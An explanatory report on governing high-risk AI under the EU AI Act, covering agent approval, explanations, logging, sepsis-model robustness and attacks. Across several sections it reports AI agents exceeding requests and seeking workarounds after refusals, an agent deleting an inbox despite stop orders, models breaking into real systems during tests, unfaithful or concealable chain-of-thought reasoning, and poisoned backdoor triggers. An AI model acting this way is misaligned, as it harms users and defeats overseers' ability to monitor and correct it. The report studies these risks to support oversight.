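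On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that a repair company had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea. The day before, a different crew had flown the aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the stabiliser. Crews could override MCAS this way, but only if they worked out the problem for themselves. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, who knew of the procedure from a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash, switched off the motor but then could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying.

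The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had tightened the limits on its MCAS flight-control software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep-angle event, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Most of these measures would have been possible in the original design, but Boeing had expanded what the software could do while keeping its old assumption about how pilots would respond.

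### Approving an agent's work

A bound on the benefits model can be fairly simple because the system has only a few possible actions. But an AI agent might read files, write programs, send messages and spend money, in an order nobody set beforehand. Its user can approve each step or only the goal, and both approaches have serious problems.

#### Every step

The best recent figures on approving every step come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal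 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. These conditions do not explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline fits what users do elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of requests in a session. It also found 31 reports in which the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

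Approvers need more than a careful reading of each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what they have to keep in mind, including the agent's goal, its multi-step plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, and argues that current interfaces do not support this.

Asking a person to review more actions can make a system less safe. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the guard referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. The percentages mean little because the rate at which the reviewer tires is an assumption and the guard was weak. But the result will be similar wherever routine requests use up attention that a dangerous one needs.

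#### Only the goal

If the user approves only the goal, the agent decides everything else. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the folders they had permission to use but still did more than anyone had asked. Some agents also looked for a workaround after a user refused an action.

Checking each action against a list of permitted ones does not close this gap. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose the benefits agency lets an agent read medical certificates and write to employers. Both are legitimate, but if the agent reads a certificate and then mentions the diagnosis in a letter to the claimant's employer, it has disclosed confidential health data.

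Users could instead set rules in advance for types of consequence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

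The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was working. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Because the experiment compared whole designs, it cannot isolate why people with rules approved more. It does show that letting users set the limits is not enough if most of their rules still require approval while the agent is working.

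#### Between the two

A plan gives a person more to judge than a single command does. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference does not measure attention alone, since a plan contains more to object to, but it suggests that people do engage with plans. A plan can still change once the work starts, so the system should also stop for approval before consequential steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that pause before such a step, show the person structured information and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Some also let the person change the action.

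An automatic check can take over the routine requests. In an experiment by Anthropic, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The classifier should never approve certain listed actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For a public agency, that would include anything that stops a person's income.

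#### Bounds that hold

A written instruction only weakly limits what an agent does. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the testers made a different mistake by relying on a restriction that they only assumed was in place. Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) criticises the models for disregarding evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing the task recklessly. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments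 had been isolated as intended.

An organisation can avoid this by enforcing the limit outside the model and then trying to break it. If the benefits agency does not want an agent to stop payments, it should give the agent an account that cannot stop them, and have a staff member try to stop a payment from that account before launch and after every software change. This takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

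## Transparency for operators, affected people and inspectors

At the benefits agency, caseworkers have to interpret flags, claimants may want to contest decisions, and inspectors may have to reconstruct a case two years later. A full record of the model's inputs and settings would help an inspector but overwhelm a claimant, while a one-page letter to the claimant would leave out most of what an inspector has to check.

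### What operators need

Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Besides the limits, tested performance and oversight measures mentioned earlier, the European Commission's text lists the system's intended purpose, the maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate" and describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article does not prescribe any explanation technique.

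Instructions that are complete are rarely concise. The agency could keep the full version for managers and give caseworkers a single page. For setting A, it might read:

| Subject | Line for caseworkers |
|---|---|
| A flag | Of 100 flagged claims, about 30 are invalid and 70 are valid. |
| No flag | Of 1,000 claims without a flag, about 12 are invalid. |
| Missed claims | The system misses about one in five invalid claims. |
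| Meaning of "invalid" | Honest mistakes count as invalid. A flag does not measure fraud. |
| Missing data | The score leaves out the last two months of payroll records. Check them before you decide. |
| Limits of testing | The figures come from claims made under last year's rules. We have not tested claims from people who work abroad. |
| Your authority | You may release any payment. Never stop one because of the flag alone. |

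Without the first line, a caseworker who knows that the system "detects 80% of invalid claims" may wrongly conclude that a flagged claim is 80% likely to be invalid.

Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment systems built on another company's language model. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. It then can't pass that information on to the deployer, who struggles to oversee the system, and applicants bear the consequences.

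### Showing uncertainty

The 30% for setting A is an average of 72% for the claims that setting B would also flag and 15% for the rest. Labelling all 13,500 claims "high risk" hides this difference. A screen with two bands could show "about 72 in 100 claims like this are invalid" for the first group and "about 15 in 100" for the second.

A label also includes the agency's judgement about how much risk counts as high, made when it set the label's threshold. People attach different probabilities to the same words, so two caseworkers may read the label differently. A frequency shows them how much more evidence they need. A claim that starts at 15% needs much stronger evidence than one that starts at 72% to reach the 90% threshold implied by the nine-to-one ratio.

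The frequency has to be calibrated, and its precision depends on how many claims the agency checked. If the agency checked 100 claims with similar scores and found 15 invalid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. With 150 invalid claims out of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 13% to 17%. The instructions should give the range, and the screen should round the figure, because the test does not support a figure as precise as "14.9%". For a type of claim that hardly appeared in testing, the screen should show the caseworker the reason why no frequency is given. The agency would have to test separately whether these displays improve caseworkers' decisions.

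### What affected people can demand

EU law gives people two rights to an explanation: the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, and a newer right in *Article 86* of the AI Act.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
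| Further condition | None | The person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc concludes that Article 86 matters only when someone has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. In the benefits example, a claimant could rely on the GDPR if the caseworker merely approved the flag, but would rely on Article 86 if the caseworker properly reviewed it. A patient whose doctor used the head-CT tool would probably have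 no right under Article 86, because the tool is classed as high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III. National or EU law can also restrict the right, so a legislature could limit what the agency reveals about how it detects fraud.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not state this aim, but it requires explanations to be "meaningful", and an explanation that does not help someone contest a decision would hardly meet that requirement.

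#### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice considered what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

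The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not easily understand them. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency had used a different result from the one it gave her, it would have to explain the difference.

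Dun & Bradstreet had refused to say more, citing trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that relies on a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This weighing should not leave the person with no information at all.

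This procedure does more to limit secrecy than to help people check the explanations they receive. An expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's score, so that the woman could verify the agency's explanation. Under the ruling, other people's data go through the same balancing as trade secrets. A claimant may therefore get an explanation that only an authority or a court can verify, and must start a dispute before either examines it.

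#### A letter to the claimant

An explanation that a claimant can use might read:

> We have stopped your payment. Software flagged your claim because your employer reported €400 a month more than you declared and because you had recently moved. Without either of these, it would not have flagged the claim. A caseworker then compared your payslips with your employer's figures and decided that you earn more than the limit. If your employer's figure is wrong, you can send us your bank statements. You can also appeal.

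The letter gives the reason for the flag separately from the reason for the decision, and it includes the figure that the claimant may want to dispute. It also describes what would have prevented the flag, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual can be true but useless to claimants, for example that they would not have been flagged if they had been twenty years older. The agency therefore has to choose facts that the claimant can check or correct, without leaving out an embarrassing one such as nationality.

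### What inspectors need

According to the European Commission's text of Article 12, a high-risk system's automatic logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It therefore does not expressly require the agency to record who reviewed a flag in a benefit system.

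Two draft standards add detail. The first, prEN 18229-1, is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published in May 2027. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system functioned to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider sets the level of traceability according to the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. An agency that could cause evictions by wrongly stopping payments would have to keep its logs for longer than the few weeks it takes to repay a claimant.

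The second draft, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2025), describes a log entry as a combination of elements such as a time, a source, an event type and the data, and gives a user's override as an example of an event. It notes that logging adds cost and can slow a system down, so the provider selects which events to log according to risk.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people exercise oversight. The benefits example supports this. If the log shows only a flag and a stopped payment, an inspector cannot tell whether the caseworker investigated the claim or simply clicked "stop". The agency could record:

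| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Time, model version, input values as they stood, score, threshold |
| Display | The frequency, reasons and warnings that the caseworker saw |
| Review | Who reviewed the claim, which records they opened, what they decided and why |
| Action | Whether a person or an automatic rule released or stopped the payment |
| Outcome | Any appeal, later correction or random check |

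The log has to contain the input values, because a link to the claimant's current file would show data that may have changed since. It has to include accepted flags as well as overrides. If payments go ahead automatically after ten days without a review, the log must distinguish them from payments that a caseworker released, or the agency will count missed deadlines as human decisions.

Detailed logs also let managers monitor caseworkers. If managers use the logs to rank staff by speed, caseworkers have a reason to open files without reading them. The agency should restrict access to the logs and decide in advance what it will use them for.

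### Explanations from feature weights

Developers often explain a complex model's score with a separate method that assigns each input a share of that score. The two best-known methods are LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

Suppose the model uses only two facts about a claim, and setting A flags every claim that scores at least 10%.

| Income discrepancy | Recent move | Score |
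|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | 4% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. For a claimant with both facts, it explains the 28 points between this claim and a reference claim with neither:

1. If the discrepancy comes first, it adds 6 points, and the move then adds 22.
2. If the move comes first, it adds 2 points, and the discrepancy then adds 26.
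3. The average over both orders is 16 points for the discrepancy and 12 for the move.

The shares add up to exactly 28, which is one reason developers like the method. But the claimant could easily misread them. Subtracting the move's 12 points from 30% gives 18%, which suggests that the claim would still have been flagged without the move. The table shows that the score would actually have been 8%, below the threshold. The move matters mainly in combination with the discrepancy, and a single share for each fact cannot show this.

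The shares also depend on the reference claim. If the developer had compared the claimant with someone who had recently moved but had no discrepancy, SHAP would have attributed all 26 points of the difference to the discrepancy.

LIME makes altered copies of the claim, scores them with the model, and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each input's coefficient in the formula is its share of the explanation. If all four versions in the table count equally, LIME gives the discrepancy 16 points and the move 12. If it uses only the claim itself and the two versions that each differ from it in one fact, the shares rise to 26 and 22. With more inputs, LIME usually draws the copies at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different results.

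LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision by testing the model on altered copies of a record. These copies can be unlike any real case, such as a 25-year-old with a retirement pension. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real records but not on the altered copies. LIME and SHAP could then present a harmless input as the reason for the decisions. An inspector who relies on explanations supplied by the provider could be deceived in the same way.

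These methods are still useful for finding faults. If they attribute a large share of the score to the number of letters sent to a claimant, the developer has probably included data that will not exist when a new claim arrives. The guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* by aai-institute also lists parts of Article 13 that explanation techniques can help to satisfy. For a claimant's letter, however, it is safer to change a fact, run the model again and report the new score. This describes what the model does, which seems closer to the "procedure and principles actually applied" than an approximation would be. As the example of tenants and homeowners showed, none of these methods can establish whether the model is right.

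### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that developers should use models people can understand directly instead of adding explanations to black-box models. A separate explanation cannot match a complex model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

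Many developers accept opaque models because they expect complex models to be more accurate. Rudin disputes this for data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous offences. In one of her examples, a model with three short rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US criminal courts to predict reoffending. Rudin reasons that a dataset often allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

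In the two-fact example, the rule "flag claims with both an income discrepancy and a recent move" reproduces every flag in setting A. A caseworker can apply it without software, and a claimant can immediately see what to dispute.

One objection to simple models is that they do worse with text and images, because individual words or pixels mean little on their own. Punzi and colleagues write that recruitment methods based on counting shared keywords are comparatively transparent but limited in capturing meaning. Such a method could miss an applicant who describes the right experience in different words. Researchers have built more interpretable models for images, but these are harder to develop than a list of rules.

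The philosopher London raised another objection in 2019. Doctors prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, so reliable evidence of accuracy may matter more than an explanation. This argument is good when applied to a diagnostic tool that has gone through careful trials. It is weaker for benefits decisions, where the agency often lacks reliable evidence about claims it never checked, and where claimants have a right to contest the reasons for a decision.

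A readable model may still be bad, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. People may also find a simple public rule easier to evade, for example by reporting a move a few months late.

Rudin's argument is strongest for records like the agency's, which consist mostly of amounts, dates and categories. The agency could build a simple model and a complex one and compare them. If the complex model found 4,000 invalid claims and the simple one found 3,950 with the same number of flags, the agency would have to decide whether finding 50 more a year justified using a model whose reasons its caseworkers and claimants could not check.

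### Written reasoning as an explanation

Suppose the agency instead has a language model read each file and recommend whether to flag the claim. Many such models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read and refers to the claimant's own circumstances. But the text explains the recommendation only if it reflects the process that produced the recommendation.

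A language model's written reasoning may not reveal what influenced its answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. A model that gave weight to a claimant's nationality could similarly write a plausible explanation based on income, without mentioning nationality.

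A model's written reasoning can still reveal problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) offered some reassurance, since a model that cannot control what it writes in its reasoning will find it harder to hide something from a monitor.

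The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. Models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and have become better at leaving out specified content when told to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that AISI found this second ability in tests with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

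OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what makes a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text generated by other models. Unwritten reasoning and control over writing are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

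Deployers may not receive the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked suppliers' documentation in May, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and that some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. If an agency logs a summary, which is itself written by a model, an inspector cannot compare it with the original. Even the full text helps only if a person or an automated monitor interprets it well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, including that the monitor recognises the harm.

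The agency should therefore treat the model's written reasoning as a lead to follow up. A mention of a claimant's nationality is a good reason to investigate, but nationality may have affected the recommendation even if the text doesn't mention it. The agency can check this more directly by changing only the nationality in a sample of files, running each version several times, and comparing the recommendations. A consistent difference would show that nationality affects the model's recommendations.

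## Building and testing for robustness

The accuracy figures in a system's instructions hold only while new cases resemble the provider's test cases. The provider therefore has to find out beforehand which differences would make the system fail, and the deployer has to notice when one occurs.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's text of Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article does not set a minimum accuracy or specify which metrics to use, and it leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

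A badly chosen metric can make a system look better than it is. In setting A, the benefits model classifies 89.5% of claims correctly (4,000 invalid and 85,500 valid). A program that never flagged anything would reach 95%, because 95% of claims are valid. The agency learns more from separate figures for invalid and valid claims. The model finds 80% of the invalid claims and wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones.

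Under the same article, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans can provide this resilience. Suppose the agency's payroll feed breaks down and the software reads every missing wage as zero. Every claim that declared a wage would then show a discrepancy. Engineers can test how the system handles such faults by giving it data with missing fields, duplicate records and amounts in the wrong currency. A system that passes these tests may still fail on faults the testers did not think of.

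The duty to control feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn" after release. A model the agency retrains once a year may fall outside that wording, but the provider should still treat the loop as a foreseeable risk under Article 9.

The article is most specific about attacks, listing several kinds that providers must guard against where appropriate. Schnitzer and colleagues note that it describes accuracy and robustness in much less detail, leaving the technical content to harmonised standards.

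### Shortcuts and the Epic sepsis model

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, had built the model, and hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. The researchers compared its scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

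They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with the condition.

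The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

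*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
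| Only before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, a flag in the last row was no more informative than picking a patient at random. Part of the decline may come from having less data early in a stay. But the model's inputs also included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the outcome in the data but does not help with the task people want the system to do. To test for one, developers can remove or change the suspected cue while keeping everything else the same, and measure how far performance falls. Passing this test shows only that the model does not depend on that cue. Testing at a new site can expose cues that nobody suspected, because accidental patterns often differ between sites.

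#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. For predictions made before clinicians had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. It therefore seems to have largely overcome the old version's dependence on treatment cues.

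At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, most of the sepsis model's flags were still wrong, with only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involving sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or received far too many alerts. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The evaluation therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

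In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Its measured performance depended heavily on whether they evaluated it by patient or by hour. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who receives the alerts experiences. If a provider declared only the 0.86, the figure would be correct, but staff would learn little from it about their workload.

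As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, according to Epic.

### Changed cases

A model can also fail because the cases change while the software stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the original Epic model's alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Within three weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

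The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But staff had to deal with the alerts whether or not they were correct, during the worst weeks of the pandemic.

Distribution shift can also come from a change in how people collect data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look. At the benefits agency, a redesigned claim form could have a similar effect.

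#### When invalid claims become rarer

Suppose invalid claims fall from 5% to 2% of the total, perhaps because a new form prevents common mistakes. The same model still flags 80% of invalid claims and 10% of valid ones.

| Setting A | 5% of claims invalid | 2% of claims invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Wrong flags | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 14% |

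The share of correct flags has halved, but the model is as good as before at telling the two kinds of claim apart, so its AUROC would not show the change. The system is also harder to justify. At the nine-to-one ratio, preventing 1,600 wrong payments outweighs only about 178 wrongful stoppages, so reviewers would have to catch over 98% of wrong flags, up from 95%, for the system to do more good than harm.

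The scores have lost their calibration too. If invalid claims have become rarer but otherwise look the same, the agency can correct the scores using odds, meaning the probability that a claim is invalid divided by the probability that it is valid:

**new odds = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)**

The overall odds have fallen from 5/95 to 2/98, so every claim's odds fall to about 0.39 times their old value. A claim scored at 90% had odds of 9, which become about 3.5. That is a probability of 78%, below the 90% threshold for stopping a payment.

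#### Testing for shift and calibration

Developers often split their data into training and testing sets at random. This puts old and new cases in both sets, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles change over time. A stricter test is to train the model on earlier years and test it on the latest one, or to leave one office out of the training data and test the model there. Developers can also change the mix of cases in the test data, for instance by doubling the share of self-employed claimants. These tests only cover changes that already appear in the records, so a model that passes them may still fail when next year's benefit rules take effect.

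To test calibration, the agency groups claims by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out to be invalid. A good overall result can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if equal numbers of tenants' and homeowners' claims score 30%, and 20% of the tenants' claims and 40% of the homeowners' claims are invalid, the scores will look perfectly calibrated even though they are too high for tenants and too low for homeowners. The agency should therefore repeat the comparison for each important group, although the results will be less precise for small groups.

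### Feedback from the system's own decisions

The feedback loop described earlier is a distribution shift that the system causes, and it can build up quickly. Suppose the agency investigates only flagged claims, its caseworkers recognise every invalid claim among them, and its records count all other claims as valid. In setting A, 4,000 of the 5,000 invalid claims enter the records as invalid. Suppose also that each new version of the model finds four-fifths of the kinds of invalid claim in its training records and none of the others. The next version finds 3,200 and the one after that 2,560. A test on the agency's records would show a detection rate of 80% every time.

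Real models would probably find some of the other claims too, so the decline would be slower. The agency can simulate several rounds of retraining before release to see how quickly performance might fall. A good result is only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about how caseworkers and claimants will react. If repeated every year, the random checks recommended earlier would show the real decline and provide training records that don't depend on which claims the model flagged.

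Feedback can also make a system look better than it is. The sepsis definition in the four-site evaluation relied partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the new model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so made its predictions appear more accurate. They think the effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not rise noticeably and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. The Boston evaluation avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to staff. This is a good test before launch, but it can't show how people will behave once they see the alerts.

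### Hostile inputs

In the benefits example, the attacks that Article 15 lists might look like this:

- **Data poisoning:** a criminal group files hundreds of harmless claims with an unusual feature, so that the next model learns to treat the feature as safe.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds into its model.
- **Adversarial examples:** a claimant alters an entry or a document just enough to avoid a flag.
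- **Confidentiality attacks:** an outsider sends the system many queries to find out whose records were in the training data.

An attacker may need only a few documents to poison a language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in models of different sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough even for the largest model, which had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that more harmful behaviour is as easy to plant. But it suggests that a provider shouldn't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

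The usual test is red teaming, in which people try to break the system using the access a real attacker might have. The agency could ask a team to get fifty forged claims past the model and give the team the same feedback that claimants receive. If the team fails, another with more time or different methods might still succeed. The team's success rate also does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because attackers do not choose cases at random. An attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly and tell others.

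The agency can also limit what an attack achieves. It can check where training records came from before each update, restrict how many queries each account can make, and keep the cap on payments and the random checks described earlier, which work even when an attack on the model succeeds.

### Language models

A language model reads free text, so it can react to differences in writing that should not affect the decision. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on patients' messages altered with typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain and dramatic language. The medical content stayed the same, but the models advised patients to manage their condition at home about 7% to 9% more often. At the benefits agency, this kind of weakness would mostly affect people who write poorly or in a second language.

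Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions, and on those the accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models trained to reason at length before answering declined least. The test was small, and the new wording may also make the questions harder for people. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the figures don't describe current systems, but both experiments are easy to repeat on new models.

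A language model can also give different answers to the same file. If it recommends a flag for a borderline claim in 70% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so whether the claimant faces an investigation depends partly on chance. The agency can test for this by having people reword several hundred real files without changing the facts, then running the original and reworded versions ten times each. It can then measure the share of files for which the recommendation changes. This is more useful than measuring average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

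A model that passes the test gives consistent answers, but they may still be wrong. The result also applies only to the version the agency tested. If a supplier hosts the model and can replace it without notice, the agency should ask for a fixed version or repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### How many test cases are enough

Some failures should almost never happen, such as the system stopping a payment without a caseworker's decision. Testers may run many cases without seeing such a failure and then want to know how rare they can conclude it is.

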